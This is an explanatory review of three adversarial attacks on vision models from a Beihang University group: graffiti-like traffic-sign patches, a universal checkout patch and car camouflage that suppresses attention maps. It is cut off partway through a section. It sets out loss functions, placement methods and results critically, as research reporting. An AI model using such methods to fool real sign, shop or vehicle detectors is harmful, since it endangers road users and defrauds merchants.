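# Physical-world adversarial patches and vehicle camouflage from Liu Xianglong's group at Beihang University

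## Background: adversarial patches, vehicle camouflage and the Beihang group

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that causes an image-recognition model to misidentify the object carrying it. Adversarial camouflage has the same purpose but covers the whole surface of an object, usually a car, as paint or a vinyl wrap would. Between 2019 and 2021, Liu Xianglong's group at Beihang University in Beijing published three attacks of this kind, one for traffic signs, one for goods at a shop checkout and one for cars.

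Xianglong Liu is the corresponding author of all three papers, which came out of Beihang's State Key Laboratory of Software Development Environment. Aishan Liu is first author of the 2019 paper, she and Jiakai Wang are joint first authors of the 2020 paper, and Wang is first author of the 2021 paper. In *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) used a method called PS-GAN to try to make patches that look like graffiti on a traffic sign but still fool the model that classifies the sign. In *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) wanted a universal patch, a single pattern that would work on almost any product. In *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) tried to find a painted pattern for cars that would fool unfamiliar models but look to people like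 ordinary decoration.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a recognition model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a neural network recognised correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They found a barely visible change for every image and every network they tried. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture in one set "ostrich".

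Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than deliberate changes do. When the same researchers covered handwritten digits in noise so heavy that people could barely read them, a network still got 51% right. The deliberate changes were less than a tenth as large and reduced accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple arithmetic explanation. In a model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, an attacker can raise every pixel that has a positive weight by a tiny amount ε and lower every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. This shifts the total by εmn, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the total shift grows with n, which is large for images. Deep networks are more complicated,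 but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work, and a fast attack based on the idea did fool them. Theorists are still working on the question. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies the weakness in convolutional networks, the type that the Beihang group mostly attacked.

### From image files to real objects

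An attacker can set each pixel of an image file exactly, but loses much of that control when altering a real object before a camera captures it. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, a survey written partly by the Beihang group, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trace the loss to two steps. The first is manufacturing, since printers and paper reproduce colour and fine detail imperfectly. The second is what they call re-sampling, in which a camera turns the object back into pixels, and the light, weather, angle, distance and camera quality each distort the pattern again.

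Early experiments had shown that an adversarial image could survive being printed and photographed with a phone, provided that the phone faced it more or less squarely. From other angles, or in other light, examples made by the standard methods tended to stop working. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered this with a procedure called Expectation Over Transformation. It draws random transformations t (rotations, changes of scale, lighter or darker exposures, camera noise) and looks for the altered input x' that does best on average across them:

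maximise E[log P(wrong label | t(x'))] − λ E[d(t(x'), t(x))]

E is the average over the random transformations. The first term rewards a high probability for the label the attacker wants. The second penalises visible difference d from the original x, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. For a solid object, t includes rendering it from a random viewpoint.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a 3D-printed turtle with a surface pattern designed to make a model classify it as a rifle. Across 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the model classified the turtle as a rifle 82% of the time, as another wrong object 16% of the time and correctly 2% of the time. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was less effective, with corresponding rates of 59%, 31% and 10%.

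A pattern that must work under a wider range of conditions needs a larger change, so physical attacks are mostly visible. In their 2023 survey, Wang and colleagues set a looser standard for them, "perceptible but not conspicuous". A visible pattern needs some innocent reason to be there, and the Beihang papers each use one from everyday life: people scrawl on traffic signs, groceries carry stickers and tags, and some owners paint their cars.

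### Patches and camouflage

Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch in December 2017 in *Adversarial Patch*, which dropped the requirement that an attack be hard to notice. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled an image of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a small sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had trained the sticker over random images, positions, sizes and rotations, so an attacker could use it without knowing anything about the scene in advance. They argued that a classifier must give one label to an image that may contain several objects, so it learns to detect the most salient one, and the patch is more salient to the network than any real object.

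Both Beihang patch papers describe the result with the same equation:

x' = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ δ

Here x is the original image, δ is the patch and x' is the image that the model receives. M is a mask the size of the image, with a 1 wherever the patch lies and a 0 everywhere else. The sign ⊙ means multiplication position by position. The formula therefore keeps the original pixel where M is 0 and substitutes the patch where M is 1. A patch completely replaces a small part of the image, whereas the attacks of 2013 and 2014 made small changes across the whole image.

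The equation doesn't limit how strange δ may look. Attackers usually add that limit by starting from a seed patch, an ordinary picture that the finished patch should still resemble. Brown and colleagues had already tried something similar with a tie-dye pattern and found that the disguised patch kept much of its effectiveness.

A flat patch suits a traffic sign or a milk carton, but it suits a car less well because a sticker on the left door cannot be seen from the right. Camouflage avoids this problem by changing the texture of a three-dimensional model. In the Dual Attention Suppression paper, Wang and colleagues treat every image as the output of a renderer, a program that produces a picture from an object's shape, its texture and the viewing conditions. The attacker keeps the shape, changes the texture and checks the result from many viewpoints.

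Later authors keep this division. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) sorts physical attacks into texture-based and patch-based. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which lists the Beihang car attack as earlier work, uses camouflage to attack driving models that process both language and images.

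### Classifiers, detectors and driving systems

The toaster sticker fooled a classifier, a model that gives a whole image one label. A car's cameras more often feed a detector, which finds the objects in an image and gives each one a box and a label. An attack that fools a classifier may not fool a detector. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to label their sticker a toaster and still recognise everything else in the picture. An attack on a detector therefore has to be designed for one, and *DPatch* (2018) was an early attempt. According to *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), detectors also tend to resist tiny pixel-level changes better than classifiers do, which is another reason work on vehicles favours large visible patterns.

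Besides the detector, the vehicle has software that plans a route, steers and brakes. A system-level test measures how all of this software performs together, for example how often the vehicle collides or how much of its route it completes. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Liu's group, warns that an error in a recognition model does not necessarily affect the system around it. A detector might miss a car in a few frames and detect it again before the planner has to act.

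### Access, transfer and measures

An attack is more impressive when the attacker needs to know less about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its internal weights, and can compute exactly which changes degrade its performance most. A black-box attacker lacks this access. The PS-GAN paper uses an intermediate category from earlier work, the semi-white-box attack, in which the attacker needs the target model to train a patch generator but not to produce new patches with it afterwards. The meaning of "black-box" varies slightly between papers. Li and colleagues allow the attacker to send the model images and see its outputs, while the Beihang group makes a pattern using one model and tests it on another.

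That second approach relies on transfer, which means that a pattern made with one model also fools a different model. Szegedy and colleagues noticed transfer from the start, but in their tests on handwritten digits, the share of one network's adversarial examples that also fooled another ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Transfer is harder with printed patterns. When Brown and colleagues showed their sticker to a phone app they had not trained against, it had some effect, but only if it filled a significant part of the picture. Transfer is also separate from universality. A patch may work on every product in a shop but fail against a second model, or it may fool many models but only on one kind of object.

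Attacks on classifiers are usually measured by accuracy, the percentage of images the model labels correctly. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, but only relative to the model's accuracy on unaltered images. A drop to 30% shows a much stronger effect if the model started at 95% than if it started at 40%.

For detectors, the Dual Attention Suppression paper reports P@0.5, the percentage of images in which the model detects the target correctly with a box that overlaps the true one by at least half. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to one side scores exactly one half. A lower P@0.5 means a stronger attack. The figure does not distinguish between mislabelling a car and missing it altogether, which matters on a road because the planner can still avoid a car labelled "truck" but not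 one the detector misses.

### Attention maps

All three Beihang attacks use attention maps, which are heat maps showing which image regions contributed most to a model's decision. The basic method is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed to explain what a network had based its answer on.

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps. Each is a small grid, and a high number in a cell means that some pattern, say a wheel rim or a stretch of fur, is present at that place. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of a late layer, chooses a class such as "car", and computes the gradient of the class score y with respect to every cell: how much the score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. Averaging these gradients over the Z cells of feature map Aₖ gives one weight for the whole map:

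αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The method then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets every negative result to zero, an operation called ReLU:

attention map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Suppose the wheel map has a weight of 0.8 for "car" and the fur map has a weight of −0.3. A cell with a wheel value of 2 and a fur value of 1 scores 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3 and appears hot. A cell with a wheel value of 0 and a fur value of 3 scores −0.9 and is set to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because those regions probably belong to other classes, and they found that without this step the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object.

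The map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for the widely used VGG network, so it shows regions of the image but no fine detail. It also depends on the chosen class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map and the "dog" map highlight different animals. "Attention" is a loose term for this, since the map records contributions to a score, not where a person would look.

PS-GAN uses the Grad-CAM map to decide where to place the patch on the image. The universal-patch method uses a variant of the map to select the pixels that form the patch's starting texture. Dual Attention Suppression attacks the map itself, searching for a texture that breaks up the high-attention region and moves it off the car. Selvaraju and colleagues had listed robustness to adversarial images among Grad-CAM's strengths, but a pattern designed to move the map is a harder test than one designed only to change the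 label.

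## Patches for traffic signs and shop products

PS-GAN lets an attacker choose roughly what a patch will look like. The universal patch does not allow that choice but can be used more widely. The Beihang researchers built both to fool classifiers and tested them first in image files, then as printed stickers.

### How PS-GAN makes a patch

PS-GAN is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which two neural networks train against each other. A generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, so the generator has to produce ever more convincing images to get past it. ("Adversarial" here refers to this contest, which by itself has nothing to do with fooling a classifier.)

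In Liu and colleagues' version, the generator G takes a seed patch δ, such as a rough sketch of a ship, and returns an altered patch, G(δ). Pasting G(δ) onto a photograph x of a traffic sign gives the patched image x'. The discriminator D takes patched and untouched photographs and estimates how likely each is to be untouched. A third network, the target model, is the sign classifier under attack.

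A fourth network, a VGG classifier, determines where the patch goes. The patch covers the area that the classifier's Grad-CAM map marks as most important. This classifier need not be the model under attack, so the method relies on different classifiers using similar parts of a sign.

Training looks for the generator that minimises, and the discriminator that maximises, the sum

L_GAN + λL_patch + γL_adv

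where λ and γ are weights that the attacker sets. The realism loss is

L_GAN = E[log D(δ, x)] + E[log(1 − D(δ, x'))]

The GAN loss is highest when the discriminator gives untouched photographs a probability near 1 and patched ones a probability near 0. The generator can lower it only by producing patched signs that pass for untouched ones, so training favours patches that blend in with their surroundings.

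L_patch is the average distance between the generator's output G(δ) and the seed sketch δ, so minimizing it keeps the patch close to the sketch. L_adv is the average of log P(true label | x') under the target model. Minimizing it makes the true label less likely, without favouring any particular wrong label. If the probability of the true label falls from 0.9 to 0.01, this term falls from about −0.1 to −4.6. An unchanged sketch would bring L_patch to zero but have little effect on the classifier, so the attacker uses the weights to balance the two terms.

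Liu and colleagues also checked whether the attention map is a good guide to where to place a patch. They retrained the attack at 64 fixed positions and recorded how much each patch had to change before half the attacks succeeded. The positions that needed the least change were where the attention map had its highest values, though the researchers judged this match only by eye.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on placement. It describes a newer attack built from similar parts: a seed patch, a generator and a Grad-CAM map. The attack was tested on the same German traffic signs against vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of tiles. With a patch covering about 2% of the image, the attack on one transformer succeeded 89.5% of the time at the position chosen using Grad-CAM, 41.5% at the centre and 1.3% at random positions.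 On another transformer, it succeeded 97.1% of the time at the Grad-CAM position and 95.1% at the centre. Position clearly matters, but an attacker can sometimes guess a good one when the sign fills the picture.

### Results on traffic signs

Liu and colleagues used 20 classes from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of more than 50,000 sign photographs, and took their seeds from a public collection of amateur sketches. They also tried everyday photographs from ImageNet, with pictures of apples, oranges and baseballs as seeds. Each patch covered about 1.5% of the image. For comparison, they ran Brown and colleagues' patch and LaVAN, a 2018 method by Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg. Neither method is designed to produce natural-looking patches.

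| Accuracy of the classifier (%) | Traffic signs | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 89.5 | 87.6 |
| Plain seed patch | 85.6 | 67.6 |
| PS-GAN | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| PS-GAN with a looser limit on distortion | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Brown and colleagues' patch | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| LaVAN | 3.1 | 4.7 |

The plain seed patch is a valuable control. On traffic signs, an ordinary sketch lowers the classifier's accuracy by 3.9 percentage points and the adversarial version lowers it by 77, so nearly all of the drop comes from the alteration. On ImageNet, an unaltered patch showing a fruit or a ball lowers accuracy by 20 points, perhaps because the classifier has to give one label to a picture that holds two objects.

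At its normal setting, PS-GAN is weaker than both rivals. It overtook them on signs only when Liu and colleagues loosened the limit on distortion, and the patch then no longer looked much like a sketch. As they loosened the limit in steps, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.9%, 7.8% and finally 1.5%. Making a patch look natural therefore weakens the attack, and the same conflict arises with painted cars.

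The looser version's lead is also very small. Every adversarial-patch accuracy in the table is, within rounding, a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that each came from a batch of 64 images. If so, PS-GAN beat LaVAN by one image on signs and tied with it on ImageNet.

To measure transfer, the researchers made patches with each of seven sign classifiers and tested them on all the others. The patches transferred well, leaving accuracy between 1.6% and 37.5%, but six of the seven classifiers were versions of two designs: VY, a small network for traffic signs, and the larger VGG16. Liu and colleagues concluded that more complex networks produce stronger patches, since those made with VGG16 left VY with 1.6% accuracy. Two other results do not fit this conclusion well. VY's accuracy was highest, at 12.5%, against its own patches, and lower against those from the other six classifiers, so VY may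 simply be easy to fool. VY's patches also lowered VGG16's accuracy more than VGG16's own patches did, to 25% compared with 31.3%.

PS-GAN's advantage in speed is much clearer. It produces a patch for a sign in 0.106 seconds, not counting the time to train its generator, compared with 61.2 seconds for Brown and colleagues' method and 65.4 seconds for LaVAN. Speed matters most to an attacker who wants many different patches, since a single patch made by Brown and colleagues' method can be used on any number of images.

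For the street test, the researchers took 64 photographs of one real "Speed Limit 20" sign from 1, 3 and 5 metres and at angles of up to 30 degrees. The classifier got 86.7% right. They then printed four patches based on sketches of an aircraft carrier, stuck them on the sign and photographed it again from the same range of positions. Average accuracy fell to 17.2%, and the wrong answers included "No Entry" and "Speed Limit 60".

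The fall is too large to be due to chance, but it was measured on only one sign. Liu and colleagues report no photographs of the sign with an unaltered sketch on it, so the street test lacks the control that made the digital result convincing. The distances are also short, since a car at 50 km/h covers 5 metres in about a third of a second. A vehicle would also first have to detect the sign in the scene, a step the experiment left out.

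### Whether people notice the patches

The 2019 paper describes PS-GAN's changes as "inapparent to human beings". In a supplement, Liu and colleagues proposed widening the definition of an adversarial example to include visible changes that suit their surroundings, arguing that people would still recognise the object without hesitation. They report no test with human viewers.

Luo, Bai and Zhao (2020), in *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image*, tested whether people notice the patches. They collected 102 answer sheets on which people marked the images that seemed to contain a synthetic patch. People marked 89.9% of the PS-GAN images, slightly fewer than the 93.6% for Brown and colleagues' patch. They marked 37.0% of the images with Luo and colleagues' own patch, which copies texture from the picture around it, and 12.2% of the unaltered images. In a longer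 paper, *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices*, Bai, Luo and Zhao (2021) wrote that PS-GAN's attempt at visual fidelity was "not effective as assumed".

These critics were promoting a rival method, and they asked people directly about patches, which a passing driver has no reason to think about. Graffiti works as a disguise if people see it and think nothing of it, so a high detection rate doesn't show that the disguise fails, though it does count against the claim that the changes are inapparent. Nobody in these papers tested whether people find the scrawls suspicious.

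Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) raise a further objection in *The Outline of Deception*. They accept that PS-GAN's output resembles graffiti but argue that such patches clash with a sign's plain background and tend to cover its number or symbol, where drivers look. A patch on a road sign also has to stay up for a long time without anyone removing it. They propose a thin ring around the sign's edge instead, which they compared with Brown and colleagues' patch and two other attacks but not with PS-GAN. Brown and colleagues' patch scored higher than the ring (0.959 against 0.929) on a standard measure of structural similarity to the original image. This is presumably because a small patch leaves most pixels unchanged even if it is garish, which makes such scores a poor substitute for asking people.

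### One patch for every product

An automatic checkout uses a camera to identify goods. In the 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues argued that existing patches depended too much on particular images and failed on types of product that were not in the training data.

The conference version, which runs under the short title *Bias-based Universal AdvPatch for ACO* (ACO stands for automatic check-out), sets out a method in two stages. Stage one looks for a good starting texture, on the reasoning that image classifiers depend heavily on texture. The researchers ran the classifier over its whole training set and picked 200 hard images, ones that it had got wrong with the lowest confidence. They then fused these into a single image by minimising

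L_f = L_s + λL_u

The style loss L_s pulls the fused image towards the textures of the hard images. Style here usually means which visual features occur together, regardless of their position. The uncertainty loss L_u pulls the fused image towards one that the classifier can't clearly assign to a single class. Since the fused image is larger than a patch, a variant of Grad-CAM then selects the pixels that most influence the classifier, and these form the starting texture.

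Stage two trains the patch, and here the researchers replaced most of the photographs with prototypes. A prototype is a synthetic image that a computer adjusts until the classifier's score for one class exceeds its scores for the others by a set margin. It may look like nothing on a shop shelf, but it concentrates whatever the classifier associates with, say, a carton of milk. The researchers put the patch on each prototype and minimised

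L_t = E[P(t | I') − max P(c | I')]

where I' is the patched prototype, t is its proper class and c ranges over all other classes. If the classifier gives the proper class 0.7 and the best wrong class 0.2, the loss is 0.5. Once it drops below zero, the label is wrong. Random rotations and distortions during training prepare the patch for different camera angles.

### Results on shop products

The tests used grocery photographs from 200 product classes, with a patch covering about 0.4% of each image. In the white-box test, against the ResNet-152 network, the universal patch cut top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the classifier's first choice is correct) to 5.42%, while the best competing patch cut it to 19.78%. The table compares the four patches in the other tests. RP2 is other researchers' method for putting black and white stickers on road signs.

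| Top-1 accuracy with each patch (%) | Universal patch | Brown and colleagues | RP2 | PS-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes unseen in patch training (ResNet-152) | 7.23 | 40.28 | 60.87 | 31.62 |
| Transfer to ResNet-101 | 22.24 | 56.19 | 73.52 | 51.26 |
| Transfer to AlexNet | 31.68 | 51.11 | 68.27 | 49.39 |
| Transfer to VGG-16 | 73.72 | 73.82 | 81.25 | 74.69 |
| Products on Taobao | 56.25 | 66.25 | 61.25 | 66.25 |
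| Products on JD | 55.00 | 72.50 | 68.75 | 63.75 |

The best support for calling the patch universal is that it was almost as effective on products outside its training classes. The researchers trained it on only 100 of the 200 classes.

Most of the white-box advantage comes from the starting texture. When the researchers started from a plain white square and changed nothing else, accuracy fell only to 17.67%, little better than the best competing method. Starting from a single hard image gave 16.11%, and random noise gave 18.96%.

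The prototypes reduce the amount of training data needed but don't make the attack stronger. Training on 1,000 prototypes lowered the classifier's accuracy to 6.51%, about the same as with 2,000 photographs (6.57%) and much lower than with 1,000 photographs (12.43%). It also took 5.1 hours instead of 6.6. The saving is smaller than it first appears, because an attacker still needs full access to the classifier to make the prototypes and a large set of labelled photographs to find the hard images in stage one.

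The patch transfers well to ResNet-101, a close relative of the network that produced it, and fairly well to AlexNet, but on VGG-16 it does no better than the patch Brown and colleagues published in 2017. Removing the style loss barely changes white-box accuracy (5.47%) but raises accuracy on ResNet-101 from 22.24% to 61.82%. The borrowed textures therefore seem to matter mainly for fooling models the patch wasn't trained against, though they don't help much with VGG-16.

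### The test on Taobao and JD

The researchers tested the patch on two commercial systems, the image recognition of Taobao and JD, which are among China's largest shopping platforms, as stand-ins for a checkout. They took 80 photographs of four products from different angles and distances. Taobao identified the product correctly in all of them and JD in 95%. With the printed patch on the products, accuracy fell to 56.25% on Taobao and 55% on JD. Taobao classified a carton of milk as decorations, and JD classified a plastic cup as aluminium foil.

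The researchers had no access to either platform's model, so this test is more realistic than the digital ones. But it lacks an ordinary sticker as a control. The researchers tried a plain white patch in the digital experiments but report no such test on Taobao and JD. Some of the loss could come from covering part of the packaging, or from putting any odd object in the picture, since apples and baseballs also caused some loss in the PS-GAN experiment.

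Like the universal patch, the three rival patches were not trained against the platforms' models, and all three still reduced accuracy. The fairest estimate of what the new design adds is therefore its lead over them. On Taobao, 45 of the 80 photographs were still correctly identified with the universal patch, compared with 49 for RP2. On JD the count was 44, compared with 51 for PS-GAN. With only four products tested, gaps of four and seven photographs are weak evidence that the new patch is better. Without a plain sticker for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining drop is adversarial.

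A second trial used four products from outside the 200 training classes. Taobao correctly identified the products in 65.63% of 64 photographs taken with the patch attached. Liu and colleagues don't report its accuracy on the same products without the patch, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Later use and criticism

Later researchers mostly cite PS-GAN for the idea of a patch with a chosen appearance. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) credits it with better visual fidelity and good transfer between networks. Besides criticizing the patches' visibility, Luo and colleagues objected that PS-GAN and Brown and colleagues' method need large amounts of training data. Luo and colleagues' method learns from a single image but must train a new series of generators for each image, whereas PS-GAN trains once and then makes patches almost instantly.

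PS-GAN also serves as a baseline, though not always a reliable one. Kazoom and colleagues describe it as black-box, targeted and unrealistic, but the original attack was semi-white-box, accepted any wrong label and was designed above all for realism. They also list a 95% success rate in a comparison table without explaining where it comes from, so the figure is weak evidence of how the graffiti-like patches perform against newer models.

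An attempt to apply this kind of training to detectors had mixed results. In *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022) trained a generator and a patch together, drawing on PS-GAN and a similar attack on steering models. They wanted to stop YOLOv3, a widely used detector, from detecting objects near the patch as well as underneath it. Their best version produced believable flowers that hid a person or cyclist they covered, but mostly just lowered the detector's confidence in nearby cars. Garish, undisguised patches worked better than the flowers.

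A defence can be assessed without repeating each attack by measuring its certified accuracy, the share of images for which it provably gives the right label whatever patch of a given size an attacker adds. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) does this on the same German signs as PS-GAN. Such a proof would cover a PS-GAN patch, which is smaller relative to the image than the patches in this paper. PatchCleanser, an existing defence that masks parts of the image in turn and compares the resulting labels, certified only 1.7% of images for a small, normally trained classifier. The paper proposes training classifiers to cope with the masks. Its test attack optimised a separate patch for each image but put it at a random position. This reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy from 97.9% to 76.1%, a much milder effect than PS-GAN had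 on VY.

Work on shops has moved from classifiers to detectors. Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, built a mock store with cameras over the shelves and tested patches that make a detector miss a product, report one that isn't there or mistake one product for another. They present this as a broader test than the Beihang group's work on Taobao and JD. In their digital trials, patches made the detector mistake one snack for a specific other snack only about a quarter of the time on average, though this is harder than causing any error at all.

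Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022) revised the Beihang group's checkout attack in *Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Checkout Using Perceptual and Attentional Bias*. They still took textures from hard images, but also trained the patch to change the classifier's attention map.

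## Camouflage that draws a model's attention away from a car

Dual Attention Suppression (DAS) repaints a car until the model's attention map no longer has a strong hot area. PS-GAN uses attention maps in the opposite way, by placing a patch where the map is hottest.

### Why attack attention

Attacking a model's attention is meant to help a pattern transfer to other models, on the premise that different models base their decisions on similar parts of an image. If several networks recognise a car mainly from its bonnet and windscreen, a texture that makes those parts useless to one network may do the same to the rest. A texture designed only to change one network's label might exploit a quirk that no other network has.

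To support the premise, Wang and colleagues show attention maps from four convolutional classifiers. The maps look much alike, but they all come from one photograph of a panda. *Generate Transferable Adversarial Physical Camouflages via Triplet Attention Suppression* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, compares six classifiers and calculates how similar each pair of maps is, again using a single picture of a panda.

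A study of image files from the year before DAS gives better evidence. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet*, Chen, He and colleagues (2020) made adversarial examples with the ResNet-50 network and counted how often the examples fooled seven other convolutional networks. Adding an attack on the attention map to a standard attack on the label raised the success rate by 11 to 17 percentage points. On DenseNet-121, for example, it rose from 67.8% to 78.7%.

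The gain depends on how the attack changes the attention map. Chen and colleagues tried one version that pushes attention towards irrelevant regions, which is close to what DAS does. Used alone, it was no better than the standard attack on DenseNet-121 (67.1%), and its largest gain on any network was 8.7 points. Their best attention-only version, which reduced attention for the correct class relative to attention for the runner-up class, reached 74.9% on DenseNet-121.

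The premise may also hold only within one family of models. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, found that convolutional networks share many attention areas with one another but fewer with vision transformers. When they used random noise to cover the areas most important to one convolutional network in 1,000 photographs, accuracy fell by up to 30% for convolutional networks and by less than 10% for transformers. Transformers may cope better with missing parts of an image, so the test doesn't prove that they rely on different areas. But it suggests that an attack on a convolutional network's attention will work less well against transformers.

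### One training step

Training changes only the car's texture T, while its shape, a mesh M, stays fixed. Each step begins with a choice of viewing conditions c, such as the camera's direction and distance, and the renderer R produces a picture of the car under them:

I = R((M, T), c)

The car has to appear in a street rather than against a blank background. *Unnoticed Yet Effective* (Xie, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to do this in a later camouflage method that follows DAS. The renderer draws the car on black, and a mask then combines the car's pixels with a background from the driving simulator CARLA.

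A classifier processes the finished picture, and a method related to Grad-CAM calculates the attention map for the correct class. From the map and the current texture, the program calculates the loss, a number that is lower when the camouflage is better. It then calculates how a small change in each part of the texture would affect the loss, and adjusts the texture to reduce it. The program then repeats the process from other viewpoints.

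This calculation has to run backwards from the loss through the attention map and the picture to the paint. The last step requires knowing how each pixel would respond to a change in the texture. Ordinary rendering software doesn't provide this information, so DAS needs a differentiable renderer, which does.

### The attention loss

The first part of the loss measures how concentrated the attention map is. The program marks every pixel above a threshold as hot and groups hot pixels that touch one another into regions. The loss is

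L_d = (1/K) Σₖ Gₖ/(N − Nₖ)

K is the number of hot regions, and N is the number of pixels in the whole map. Nₖ is the number of pixels in region k, and Gₖ is the sum of their values. A region scores highly if it is hot, which makes Gₖ large, or if it covers much of the map, which makes N − Nₖ small.

If an attention map has 100 pixels and one hot region of 20 pixels whose values add up to 16, the loss is 16/(100 − 20) = 0.20. If the attack breaks that region into two regions of 5 pixels, each adding up to 2, each region scores 2/(100 − 5), or about 0.02. The loss is the average of the two scores, so it also falls to about 0.02.

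Most of that fall comes from cooling, since the total heat has dropped from 16 to 4. Splitting the region lowers the loss even without cooling. Two regions of 10 pixels, each with a sum of 8, contain as much heat as the original region, but each scores 8/90, so the loss is only 0.09.

Averaging can also make the loss misleading. If the original region stays the same and a single pixel elsewhere becomes hot, with a value of 0.6, the new region scores about 0.006 and the average falls from 0.20 to 0.10. The loss halves, although the car is as prominent in the map as before. Training is unlikely to steer towards this outcome, because the number of regions changes in jumps and so provides no gradient. The heat Gₖ does provide one, so in practice each step mostly cools the existing hot regions, which shrink or split as pixels drop below the threshold.

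The formula also doesn't include the car's position, so a region of high attention in the background raises the loss just as much as one on the car. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the aim as moving attention from the car to its surroundings. Xie and colleagues build that aim into their own loss, which penalises attention inside the car's outline and rewards attention outside it.

### Keeping the picture recognisable

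The attention loss alone would allow any texture, however strange. DAS therefore starts from a seed picture, in the main experiments a smiling face, painted on the car as the initial texture T₀. A second loss keeps the result close to it:

L_e = ‖(βE + 1) ⊙ (T − T₀)‖²

Here T − T₀ is the change from the seed at each point of the texture. E is 1 along the edges in the picture, such as the outline of the face or the mouth, and 0 elsewhere. The weight β makes the penalty for a change on an edge (1 + β)² times the penalty for an equal change elsewhere. The reasoning is that people recognise things largely by their shapes, so a face with altered colours but intact outlines still looks like a face.

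A third term, L_s, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. It discourages speckled patterns, which look odd and are hard to print accurately. The complete loss is

L_d + λ(L_e + L_s)

where λ sets how much appearance counts against attack strength. In their 2024 article, Wang and colleagues raised λ in steps and found that the classifiers' accuracy rose and then levelled off, so this attack also weakens as the pattern becomes more natural.

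The "dual" in the method's name refers to model attention and human attention. Wang and colleagues argue that people notice salient things such as suspicious distortions, and will overlook a camouflage without them. But the method calculates only the model's attention. L_e measures distance from a chosen picture and doesn't estimate where people look. A large smiling face on a car could easily attract attention, so, like PS-GAN's graffiti, it has to pass as harmless.

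### Classifiers in the simulator

Wang and colleagues used CARLA to produce 12,500 training images and 3,000 test images of a car. They placed the camera 5 to 20 metres from the car in eight directions and tilted it at four angles from 22.5 to 90 degrees. If those angles are measured from the horizontal, as is usual, the camera always points down at the car, so the images are closer to what a roadside camera or drone would capture than to what another driver would see.

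The DAS texture lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-152 classifier from 73.51% to 32.49%. The table also includes three other classifiers and two harmless textures from the 2024 article by Wang and colleagues, which reuses the same test images. MeshAdv, an earlier attack on three-dimensional objects, does not use attention maps.

| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-152 | Inception-V3 | DenseNet | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
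| Unpainted car | 73.51 | 74.36 | 71.91 | 40.62 |
| Plain smiling face | 55.02 | 62.22 | 75.38 | 58.00 |
| Ordinary camouflage pattern | 53.96 | 59.24 | 71.51 | 39.69 |
| MeshAdv | 35.33 | 42.31 | 58.04 | 32.44 |
| DAS | 32.49 | 39.86 | 55.42 | 30.18 |

Accuracy is lowest with DAS in every column, so the pattern transfers between models. However, DAS beats MeshAdv by only two to three points, a modest margin for a method designed to transfer. Accuracy falls most on ResNet-152, a deeper version of the ResNet-50 network that supplied the attention maps for training.

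VGG-19 is a poor test of the camouflage because it recognises the unpainted car only 40.62% of the time. In the 2024 article, any of six labels counts as correct, including "taxi", "jeep" and "race car", so confusing a jeep with a taxi does not explain the low accuracy.

### How much the picture does by itself

Any large picture on a car might confuse a classifier, so an unpainted car is the wrong baseline for judging the attack. The DAS paper includes an ablation, which switches off part of a method to see what the rest does. With the attention loss off and the other two terms on, the texture remains essentially the smiling face.

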